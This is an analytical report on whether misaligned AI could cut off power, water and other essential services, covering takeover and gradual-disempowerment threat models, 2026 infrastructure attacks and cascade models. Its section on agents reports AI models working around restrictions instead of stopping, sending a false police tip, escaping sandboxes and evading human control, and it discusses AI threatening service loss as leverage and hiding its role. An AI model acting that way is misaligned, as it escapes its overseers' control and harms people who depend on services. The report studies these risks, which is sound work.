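Bales's main reason is that some harms leave a society less able to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies use up staff and money, as COVID-19 did in Britain, where the health service had little spare capacity at the peaks. People who can pay for a private hospital have less reason to rescue the public one. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what has gone wrong.

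However, harms can also interact in helpful ways. Bales acknowledges in a footnote that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms, but sets such cases aside to explore how things could go badly. That is a reasonable way to describe a threat, and Bales claims only that the threat is plausible enough to study. An estimate of its probability would have to include the helpful interactions.

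The last claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales sees three main ways this could happen: a few people, companies or states could gain extreme and lasting power; competing groups could delegate so many decisions to AI that nobody controls the outcome; or AI systems could seize power from a society too disorganised to stop them.

None of these end states is a general loss of electricity, water or money. In Bales's model, blackouts and hospital shutdowns come earlier and exhaust a society that also has other problems. This supports the idea that losing services is dangerous, but gives little support to Burton-White's picture, in which that loss is itself the catastrophe.

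### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a version of this loss of control in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It tells stories of human extinction that no single person or machine causes. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues regardless of who takes part. Critch's main example is the competitive pressure on companies to produce.

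In the story of the production web, companies adopt AI management software, and those closest to full automation negotiate faster and win more business. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they eventually form a self-sufficient web. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are well defended. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

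Critics of the story replied that it described ordinary misalignment. An AI that really served a company's shareholders would have no reason to maximise production for its own sake. It would tell the board what was happening, and when food ran short it would work as hard on food as it had on factories. Keeping people alive should take very little of such an economy's output.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small errors can build up. If a system keeps 0.9999 of its alignment at each of a million steps, what remains at the end is

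0.9999<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>,

which is effectively nothing. The errors would creep in because meetings between the automated chief executive and the board take time. A board that insisted on them would fall behind its competitors, so it tells the system to go ahead without them. Every board would like all the others to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch therefore thinks that research on bargaining between AI-run companies deserves more attention than it gets.

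This explains well how owners might stop supervising their companies, but it explains the loss of food and water less well. The calculation assumes that every error multiplies the one before and that nobody corrects any of them. If shareholders were going hungry, the error would be unusually clear, and even a board that had stopped meeting would probably meet to deal with it. The scenario requires that shareholders and boards notice the problem only after they have lost the power to intervene.

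### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument that does not depend on AI systems seeking power or betraying anyone. They think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they think a less visible reason matters more: these systems cannot work without people.

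In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and around 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy a coffee because they have money, and they usually have money because someone needs their work. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even dictators have some reason to keep their citizens educated and reasonably content. Past regimes could treat their people terribly, but eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs.

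AI weakens this arrangement by doing the work that people did. Companies that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that a machine may soon have, which makes them more dependent on the machine. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, because companies that gain from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The early signs may even be encouraging. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

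Economic disempowerment could take two forms. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable and may grow richer through shares, government payments or a basic income, but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop maintaining supply chains that only people use.

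Only absolute disempowerment involves people going without services. Under relative disempowerment, the power stays on, the water may be cleaner than before and payments may never fail. A town's residents could have excellent services but be unable to change the tariff, the route of a new power line or the company in charge. Outage records would show nothing wrong. Describing the most extreme form of economic disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The production web scenario also includes a long period like this, in which the companies still keep people content.

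People who lose influence over a system can later lose the services it provides, because they cannot make it keep providing them. But this does not always follow. Retired people today do little paid work and still receive electricity, health care and pensions, because they vote and own property and the law protects them. The main question is whether such rights would survive if almost nobody's work were needed. The example of retired people is only weak evidence that these rights would survive, because the state today needs workers, and those workers expect to retire one day.

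### Redistribution, better AI and revolt

One reply to the argument is that governments could share out the proceeds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the scenario from AI displacing workers to people being unable to afford to survive, and places much of the remedy late in that chain, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Sharing the proceeds would deal with absolute disempowerment for as long as the payments continued, but it would not restore anyone's influence, and recipients would depend on whoever sent the money.

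Another reply, which critics also made to Critch, is that well-aligned AI systems would look after their owners' interests. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, because competition would still push people out. Bales adds that a system can serve one group faithfully at everyone else's expense. It may also pursue something easy to measure, such as national income, instead of what people want, such as good lives. Good alignment would still help, because aligned systems would give people honest advice about what they were losing, but people would have to act on it while they still could.

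Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would be as passive as the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues imply. Those scenarios contain feedback that makes the danger grow but none that holds it back. Disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers recently went on strike for limits on AI. Jedlička thinks that the professionals AI now threatens may organise better than earlier workers did, and that fear of advanced AI could change politics before the AI arrives, which might make the prediction self-defeating.

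Jedlička also objects that the gradual scenarios assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so they will probably automate at different speeds. A country that automated more slowly might still have the engineers and clerks who run everyday services after its neighbours had let theirs go.

The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, because her story includes riots and her diagram of the slow path allows for local recoveries. Resistance also doesn't necessarily protect services. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, as Jedlička says is generally true of such revolts, and a violent conflict over AI could damage power stations and hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues can also reply that a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers.

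Still, Jedlička makes a smooth slide into powerlessness look unlikely. People would have years to notice that their jobs were disappearing, and early on they would still have votes, savings and the ability to stop work. It is uncertain whether they would use these in time, and Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

### The sudden and slow versions compared

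*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. This description fits the production web and gradual disempowerment, but it fits Kasirzadeh's story poorly because someone orchestrates the attack on the grids. The table therefore lists the intent behind the build-up separately from the intent behind the final event where the two differ. It also marks where a writer gives no timescale.

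| Version | Cause | Intent | Speed | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton-White's cut-off | A misaligned AI system removes access to information and communication | Deliberate | In stages, with no timescale given | Survivors forage and large societies disappear |
| The strike in *Safety Cases* | AI systems that run essential services threaten to bring them down | Deliberate | Probably years to gain control, then minutes | Developers give in, or a severe outage follows |
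| Christiano's correlated automation failure | A shock makes many automated systems fail together | None needed for the first failures; influence-seeking makes the loss permanent | Years of build-up, then a rapid collapse | People permanently lose control to AI systems |
| Kasirzadeh's perfect storm | Social harms from AI weaken society before a cyberattack on power grids | Mixed during the build-up; deliberate in the attack | Over a decade of decline, then a sudden crisis | Blackouts, economic collapse and war, perhaps irreversible |
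| Bales's polycrisis | Several harms from AI make one another worse | Mixed: misuse, accidents and side effects | Coming decades | Extreme concentration of power, loss of control to AI, or AI takeover |
| Critch's production web | Competition drives automated companies to produce without regard for people | No single agent intends it | Gradual, with no timescale given | Extinction as farmland, water and oxygen run out |
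| Relative disempowerment, in Kulveit and colleagues | AI replaces people's work and participation | None needed | Gradual, with no timescale given | Services continue, but people have little say over them |
| Absolute disempowerment, in Kulveit and colleagues | AI-run businesses outcompete people for basic resources | None needed | Gradual, with no timescale given | People cannot meet basic needs, and extinction is possible |

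## Checking how an AI system could start the loss

Whether a society loses its services suddenly or slowly, at some point something has to stop working. AI could play a part in that in any of these ways:

- An AI component in a control system makes a mistake, for example by badly underestimating how much electricity a city will need.
- An AI agent, which is a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, does something nobody intended.
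- People use AI to attack a service.
- A service stops because the company that supplies its AI has stopped.

The misaligned system that Burton-White imagines would most likely be an agent doing something nobody intended. When criminals use AI to break into a water company, the AI is doing what its users want. A component that makes a mistake may have the right goal but perform its task badly, or it may have learned the wrong goal, like the water company's system that learned to suppress fault reports. A supplier can go offline for reasons unrelated to how its models behave.

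### What AI runs and what it only advises on

An AI component can only black out a city if somebody has given it control of the power supply. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) report in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that in the United States AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and protecting communications networks, and that critical infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on it for their core operations.

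"Core operations" is a broad term, though. A grid operator's core operations include both software that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand and software that opens circuit breakers. An engineer can ignore a forecast that looks odd, but if software opens a breaker by mistake, people lose power before the engineer knows about it.

An AI system might analyse records, recommend an action, carry out an action once a person approves it, or act alone within set limits. Strictly, it runs the service only when it acts alone, but approval can become a formality. Suppose a control room operator has to approve 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. Even with no breaks or other work, the operator has only two minutes for each. If the recommendations have turned out well for a year, the operator will probably stop checking most of them.

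Automation is also much older than modern AI. The relays that disconnect a damaged power line within a fraction of a second follow fixed rules, not rules learned from data, and so do pumps that start when a tank runs low. Counting these devices as AI would wrongly imply that AI has been running the grid for decades.

Some of the better figures on AI use come from hospitals. In 2024, 71% of non-federal general hospitals in the US used predictive AI built into their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023, according to a data brief from the US health department's technology office. Most used it to estimate how an inpatient's condition was likely to develop. These estimates are advice, because a doctor or nurse still decides how to respond. Some hospitals also used it for scheduling and billing, where a mistake could more easily go through without anyone checking.

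Comparable figures for power, water and telecommunications are hard to find. Counting the companies that use AI would not measure how much they let it control, since a utility with a chatbot for billing questions would count the same as one that let AI run its pumps. Telecommunications companies have probably given AI the most control, because software already routes their traffic and a dropped call usually does little harm. Water companies have more reason to be careful. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its foreign partners published principles for using AI with the computers that control physical equipment, and they advised against letting large language models make safety decisions.

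So AI probably advises in many places and acts alone in far fewer, though for power and water this is partly a guess. AI may come to act alone more often. Pendleton and colleagues expect it to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

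### The objection that careful industries adopt AI slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can kill people. Organisations in these fields want evidence that a system works, regulators often require it, and failures are harder to anticipate in more complex models. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

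If they are right, the versions that depend on AI running most essential services are a long way off. These include Christiano's correlated automation failure and the strike described in *Safety Cases*.

The hospital figures only partly support the objection. Adoption by seven in ten hospitals is not slow by most standards. At five percentage points a year, the remaining 29 points would take about six years, although adoption rarely grows at a steady rate. But these hospitals have mostly adopted software that gives advice. The figures don't show them letting software prescribe drugs or discharge patients unsupervised, which is the kind of handover Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. The sepsis tool supports both sides of the argument, since hospitals bought it widely before they knew how poorly it worked, but doctors could still overrule it.

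The objection also doesn't cover attackers. A water company that is cautious about adopting AI may be fairly safe from its own AI, but a hacker can still use AI to study its equipment. Slow industries may even be easier targets, because they keep old equipment for a long time. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace made this point to the Associated Press in *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (Chan, Burrows and Hadjicostis, 2026). She said that while organisations spend heavily on AI, the systems that keep food cold and water clean often run on hardware that "has not been funded since installation".

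### Mistakes by AI components

As of early December 2026, there is no well-documented case of a mistake by an AI component cutting off power or water to a large population. Pendleton and colleagues describe this as a possibility. They say that an AI model's failure at a bank might give a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power or water. Mistakes like those of the sepsis tool have already happened and can harm individual patients, but the hospitals stayed open.

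The consultancy Gartner has forecast that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Critics have pointed out that Gartner published no method for the forecast. Without one, readers can't tell whether it is based on incident data, a survey of engineers or an analyst's guess, or how long a shutdown would have to last to count.

The forecast is also less frightening than it sounds, because it covers so many countries. Apart from its two regional unions, the G20 has 19 members. Suppose each has a 3% chance per year of such a shutdown, and that the chances are independent (the 3% is invented). The probability of at least one shutdown somewhere over two years is

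1 − 0.97<sup>38</sup> ≈ 0.69.

Gartner's forecast would then be more likely than not to come true, even though each of these countries would have about a 94% chance of getting through both years without a shutdown. "Misconfigured" means that people set the system up badly, so if the forecast comes true, it will be evidence that utilities need to test their software better, and only weak evidence about misaligned AI.

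### Agents that do something nobody intended

The best evidence of misalignment comes from AI agents that did very little damage. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during testing or internal use. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

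In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026).

Models from companies other than Anthropic have also been involved. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) describes models from companies like OpenAI breaking out of their sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them, and attacking or tampering with government and corporate systems. Chan and colleagues also mention a string of revelations that AI systems had hacked into organisations while evading human control. These accounts are compatible with "minimal impact", although they sound much worse, because a system can do something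 alarming and cause almost no harm.

These cases are misalignment in a modest sense, because neither Anthropic nor anyone using Claude wanted it to get round the restrictions. They don't show a system that aims to harm people, and none of them is known to have interrupted power, water, health care or payments. But a tendency to get round restrictions could cause an outage. Suppose a water company asks an agent to finish a maintenance job by Friday, and a safety lock prevents it from restarting a pump. An agent that treats the lock as an obstacle, as Claude treated many restrictions, might restart the pump while somebody was repairing it.

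The delay is perhaps more worrying than the false tip. A police department can discard a bad tip at any time, but a water company that took two months to notice a wrong setting might already have made people ill. Even so, this is far from Burton-White's permanent cut-off. Skirting a restriction to finish a task is not evidence that an agent aims to withhold services from anyone, and a system that planned to do so would have to keep control while people tried to switch it off.

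### People who use AI to attack utilities

Attackers disrupted utilities in 2026 and used AI in at least one campaign. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes an August warning from US officials that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device common in critical infrastructure. The same type of device had played a key role in a series of attacks on American water systems. In some towns, the attackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

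Around the time those attacks began, a British power plant shut down for four days after a break-in that the Telegraph attributed to hackers backed by Iran. The shutdown did not affect Britain's wider power supply. Nobody has said publicly what kind of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached, and Sabin reports no specific use of AI there. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks has medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Even if he is right, the group may have used AI in only one of them.

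AI mostly saves attackers time. According to Mueller, they once had to obtain the specialised equipment or study its manuals before they could attack it, and AI now reduces the work and expertise this takes. Nothing suggests that a misaligned system chose the targets. An AI model that writes a harmful script on request may be breaking its maker's rules, but it is doing what its user asked, so the failure is in the safeguards against misuse.

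Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it "highly likely" that by 2028 somebody will attack the country's critical infrastructure with ransomware involving AI-powered malware, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says*. Ransomware is malicious software that blocks a victim's systems or data until the victim pays. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" normally means a probability of about 80% to 90%.

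NCSC's *Cyber chief* announces the forecast with a headline about the UK "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which readers could easily mistake for a forecast of power cuts. An attack can fail, or encrypt the office computers while the turbines keep running, and AI-powered malware could be a small part of it. Even when a ransomware gang does cut off services, it has a reason to restore them, as does an AI system that cuts them off in order to bargain.

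In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers it highly likely that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change what they want. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, says in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that the danger comes from old weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit on an enormous scale.

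Defenders can use AI to find the same weaknesses, and so far they seem to be keeping up. Horne says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. AI has since helped find many more flaws, but by early November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number that attackers exploit. That is mildly reassuring for equipment that still gets updates, but machines that their makers no longer support remain vulnerable, as European supermarkets learned in the autumn.

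### The supermarket refrigerators

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers tampered with refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets, and fresh food spoiled. Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* counts at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, up to 100 from Coopérative U, about 30 from Monoprix and several from E.Leclerc. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Paris prosecutor's office put the number of victims at around 700. Three weeks later, a second wave hit at least half a dozen other countries, including Sweden, Belgium and Ireland, and ruined tons of food at a cost of millions of euros.

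The evidence suggests that a rogue AI agent was not behind the attack. Paul Chichester, director of operations at the NCSC, said that "this wasn't an AI attack". Carignan told the Associated Press that there was no evidence of AI and that the attackers had not needed it. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told the Senate that the attackers had used no advanced technique and that the stores lacked basic protections. ANSSI has published advice on protecting such systems since 2014, but has no power to make supermarkets follow it.

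The Belgian cybersecurity agency was less certain. Its spokesperson, Katrien Eggers, said on 2 November that it did not yet know whether the attackers had used AI, and might never find out who they were. Two days later, the pro-Russian groups NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest claimed responsibility in a video. Their claim is unproven, but Lazzaroni (2026) notes in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos* that both groups had shown interest in this sort of equipment well before October.

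AI's role is therefore unconfirmed, and probably small or nil. Nothing points to a misaligned system. In *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026), Dominique Schelcher, chief executive of Coopérative U, called the attack unprecedented. But Danfoss, one of the equipment makers, had already told its customers about similar attacks on Russian supermarkets at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, and on 40 stores in Israel. Attackers could evidently carry out such attacks in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

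The attack is still useful evidence about service loss because it shows that one weakness in widely used equipment can affect shops across a continent on the same night. It also shows that repairs can be made locally. At the start of the early shift, a butcher in Athens found the controls of a refrigeration unit set to 150°C. A technician regained control in two hours, and the meat did not spoil.

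### Suppliers that stop

Danfoss also shows how a supplier can put a service at risk without going offline. It had stopped supporting some older controllers. In an October 2025 newsletter, it gave recent European security legislation as a reason, because continued support would have legally required it to keep providing security updates. The refrigerators kept working, so shops had no pressing reason to replace the controllers. From December 2027, a new EU law will require manufacturers to support such products for a period that reflects their expected lifetime.

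An AI supplier could stop providing its product more abruptly. Many AI products run on the supplier's computers, so customers may lose the product on the same day if the supplier has a technical fault, goes bankrupt or withdraws a model. Pendleton and colleagues point out that a handful of companies receive most of the investment in AI. A blackout could also stop an AI system that a grid operator relies on to restore power.

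There is no well-documented case yet of a power or water company having to stop operating because its AI supplier did. Cloud outages have taken down many online services at once, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted hospitals and airlines, but neither required an AI failure. If most utilities use AI only for advice, losing a supplier would just make their work slower and less convenient.

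Misalignment could cause a loss of service indirectly. Suppose a developer discovers that a widely used model has begun to work around restrictions, and that hospitals in thirty countries use it to manage their drug orders. Withdrawing the model at once may be the safest way to deal with it, but could itself cause the loss of service. Anthropic could suspend internet access for its internal evaluations without much harm to anyone else. A developer would find the decision far harder if patients depended on the system, and might delay it. The strike in *Safety Cases* involves the same difficulty, except that the AI deliberately threatens the loss of service.

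### Hinton's Chernobyl

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gave the Guardian a much more urgent warning: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." He did not necessarily mean a nuclear accident. EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) describes two separate possibilities from the interview. In one, an AI-enabled attack on a power grid causes a massive brownout, a drop in voltage that dims lights and can stop equipment from working. In the other, the financial system is down for a week. Landymore's account combines them, so that the brownout takes down the financial system. That would be considerably worse, and Hinton may not have predicted it.

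Landymore also leaves open whether the AI systems would act on their own or for people who meant harm. Only an attack that AI systems started on their own would support a claim about misalignment. Judging by the events of 2026, a human attacker looks more likely in the near term. People have already attacked water systems with the help of AI, and the known actions of rogue agents have done little damage.

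Hinton's warning can be tested because it has a deadline. If 2027 ends without a major incident of this kind, he will have been wrong, at least about the timing. No such incident had happened by early December 2026. But neither account of the interview includes a calculation behind the date, so the warning is an informed person's judgement. Hinton compared the recent incidents with AI agents to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which caused far more fear than injury.

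Hinton also told the Guardian, "We could recover from it." Hinton's point was that such a shock might make world leaders pay attention. The warning is therefore weak support for Burton-White's scenario, which depends on nobody recovering.

### Blaming AI for an outage

Any large outage in the next few years will probably be linked to AI in some way. Attackers may have used AI to write code, the utility may have used it to forecast demand, or a commentator may simply assume it was involved. Two questions help sort these cases. Would the outage probably have happened without AI? And did an AI system do something its users did not want?

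| Event in 2026 | Would it probably have happened without AI? | Did an AI do something its users did not want? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on supermarket refrigeration | Yes | No sign of it |
| Attacks on US water systems | Perhaps, but more slowly or in fewer places | No sign of it |
| Shutdown of a British power plant | Unclear, since too little is public | No sign of it |
| Claude's actions on real websites | No | Yes, though with minimal impact |

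Of the four events, only one clearly involved misalignment, and it was also the only one that interrupted no service. Someone who groups all four under "AI threatens infrastructure" may wrongly conclude that misaligned AI has already caused such interruptions.

This mistake also distorts trends. Suppose a country has 200 serious outages in a year (all figures here are invented). AI plays no part in 190 of them, attackers who use AI cause nine, and an agent acting against its users' wishes causes one. A newspaper could truthfully report ten outages involving AI. If attackers who use AI cause 18 the next year and nothing else changes, the newspaper's total almost doubles to 19, even though misaligned AI still caused only one outage.

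The remedies also differ. Supermarkets could have prevented most of the damage to their food by replacing or protecting old refrigeration controllers. No progress in aligning AI would have helped them, because a model that obeyed its users perfectly would also obey an attacker. New controllers would not have stopped Claude from sending a false tip to the police.

AI may have been involved in an attack even if investigators find no trace of it. Carignan's remark that the refrigerator attacks did not require AI is a good reason to doubt its involvement, but attackers could have used AI to plan them without leaving evidence on the supermarkets' equipment. A misaligned system might also hide its part in an attack to keep its position. How strongly a lack of evidence counts against AI involvement depends on what the investigators could examine. Anthropic needed two months to find the false tip,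 even though it ran Claude itself. A water company investigating an outage may have no access to the computers that the attackers or their AI used.

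## Tracing how one failure spreads to other services

When one service stops, others that need it may stop too, some at once and some hours later, when their batteries or fuel run out. A dependency map lists what each service needs, how soon the service fails without it, and what backup it has. A reader can use the map to check a chain like Burton-White's, from lost communications to lost water and health care, one step at a time.

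### Drawing the map

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts the links between services into four kinds. A physical link carries something material, such as the electricity that drives a water pump. A cyber link carries information, such as the bank approval that a card terminal needs. A geographic link exists when two services are close enough for one event to hit both. Any other connection is a logical link, which usually works through prices, rules or people's decisions.

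Services that seem independent can fail together because they share a location. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, mapped the European buildings that house internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to one another. Of 552 such buildings, 255 hold more than one exchange. A company that connects to two exchanges for safety may therefore depend on a single building, power supply and set of generators.

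Logical links are probably the easiest to miss, and the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) notes that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025) reports that when Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, cash withdrawals surged in the parts of Spain that still had electricity. People there saw the news and wanted banknotes, so the failure spread without a physical connection.

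Each link also needs some times. Suppose an outage lasts *T* hours, the backup lasts *b* hours, and the service takes *r* hours to restart once power returns. If *T* is no greater than *b*, nobody notices. Otherwise the service is down for

*T* − *b* + *r* hours.

The industry standard for data centres requires enough fuel for 12 hours, and Spain's grid was down for 16. A Spanish data centre with only the required fuel and no delivery would have been down for four hours, plus the time it took to restart, which people tend to forget. In many parts of Spain, phone and internet connections did not come back until two hours after the electricity did (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025, *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems*).

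### A power cut, hour by hour

In this example, a town loses power at noon and does not get it back for 30 hours. The battery lives below for cash machines and card terminals are the usual values Cremades and colleagues give for Spain. The other figures are invented.

| Service | What it needs | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Cash machines | Power and a network connection | Battery for 10 to 20 minutes |
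| Mobile phones | Power at the masts | Batteries for 3 hours |
| Card payments | A working terminal, till and network | Terminal battery for about 24 hours |
| Water | Power for the pumps | A hilltop tank holding 6,000 cubic metres |
| Hospital | Power, water, phones and staff | Generators with fuel for 24 hours |

At noon, small shops lose their tills and scales. Their card terminals still have a day of battery, but are of little use to a grocer who cannot weigh or price anything. By 12:20 the cash machines are off.

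At 3 p.m., the phone masts stop working. The supermarket has a generator, but its terminals can no longer reach the banks, so card payments stop there too unless the terminals can approve purchases offline. The hospital cannot call in extra staff, and somebody who collapses at home cannot call an ambulance.

**At midnight**, the tank is empty, because the town has used 500 cubic metres of water an hour for 12 hours. The hospital still has half its fuel, but dialysis and cleaning both take a great deal of water.

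At noon the next day, the hospital's fuel runs out, six hours before the power returns. A tanker arrives in time only if someone can order one without a phone, the roads are clear, and the depot can pump diesel without mains electricity.

A planner who includes phones and water on the map will see that the hospital has its first serious problem after three hours and its next after twelve. The link from the grid to the hospital, taken alone, would suggest that the hospital was safe for 24 hours. The backups can also share a weakness. The hospital, the water company and the phone company may each have a sensible contract for emergency fuel, but if all three contracts are with the same firm and it owns only two tankers, it may be unable to supply them all at once.

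### Two networks that need each other

In the town, failures spread mostly from the grid to other services. But grid engineers also need communications to control their equipment, so a loss of communications can disrupt the power supply, and the loss of power can then take down more communications. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents a simple model of this loop.

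The model has two networks, say of power stations and computers, each with the same very large number of nodes. Within each network, links join nodes at random, with an average of *k* links per node. Each power station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A node works only while its partner works and it belongs to the large connected core of its own network.

Now destroy some nodes at random, so that a share *p* survives. In a single network, a node belongs to the core if it survived and at least one of its links leads to the core. If the core contains a share *S* of all the original nodes, then

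*S* = *p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kS*</sup>),

where *e*<sup>−*kS*</sup> is the chance that none of a node's links reaches the core. In the paired networks a node needs a route to the core on both sides, so the bracket comes in twice:

*S* = *p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kS*</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

Squaring the bracket changes how the network ends. The core of a single network shrinks smoothly and reaches zero when *p* falls to 1/*k*. The core of the pair still holds 1.2564/*k* of the nodes when *p* reaches 2.4554/*k*, and just below that it vanishes altogether. Solving the equations for *k* = 4 gives these figures:

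| Nodes destroyed | Core left in a single network | Core left in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network fails completely only after losing 75% of its nodes, though little of it is left long before then, while the pair fails completely after losing about 39%. An extra two percentage points of damage takes the pair from keeping over a third of its nodes to keeping none.

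Eight rounds into the collapse, an operator could reasonably think that the worst was over. With 40% of the nodes destroyed, the core falls to 53% in the first round of failures, 43% in the second and 39% in the third. The losses keep shrinking, to about 1.5 percentage points by the eighth round. Then they grow again, and nothing is left after the fifteenth.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few very well-connected hubs makes a pair of networks that depend on each other more vulnerable to random failures, although it protects a single network because the hubs hold it together. In a pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node does.

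### Real grids follow power flows

The main criticism of this model is that connectivity alone does not determine which parts of a grid lose power. When a transmission line fails, its current shifts to other lines and may overload one that is far away. A substation can therefore lose power while still connected to every power station in the country. A region cut off from the rest of the grid can also keep its power if it generates about as much as it uses.

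Shreedhar and colleagues simulated the loss of the most central 5% of high-voltage substations on their map of Europe. This directly cut power to only 0.1% of the places where an internet exchange operates. Once the grid broke into islands, the share rose to between 9% and 52%, depending on whether the islands could balance their own supply and demand. Most of the damage came from the spread, as Buldyrev and colleagues would expect, but connectivity alone gives only a wide range for its size.

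*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali and colleagues, 2017) used a model with actual power flows, in which communications also help operators control a failure as it spreads. In all but the most extreme case, connecting the power and communications networks more closely made them less vulnerable, the opposite of what the simple model predicts.

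The simple model also leaves out batteries. In the model, a node fails as soon as its partner does, but a real phone mast can run for a few hours without the grid and a data centre for perhaps half a day, which leaves time for repairs. The 39% is therefore not an estimate for any country. The model is still useful for showing that a threshold may exist, and it raises the practical question of which pairs of services depend on each other without any backup.

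### One supplier and many customers

Services that don't depend on one another can also fail together when a product they all bought fails. A map that lists only services won't show this, so it needs to list their suppliers too.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software for detecting intruders. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of data where it had only 20, which crashed computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But the software's buyers are large organisations, so the crashed machines included those of airlines, banks, broadcasters and hospitals. Some American hospitals cancelled non-urgent operations, and many English family doctors lost access to patient records.

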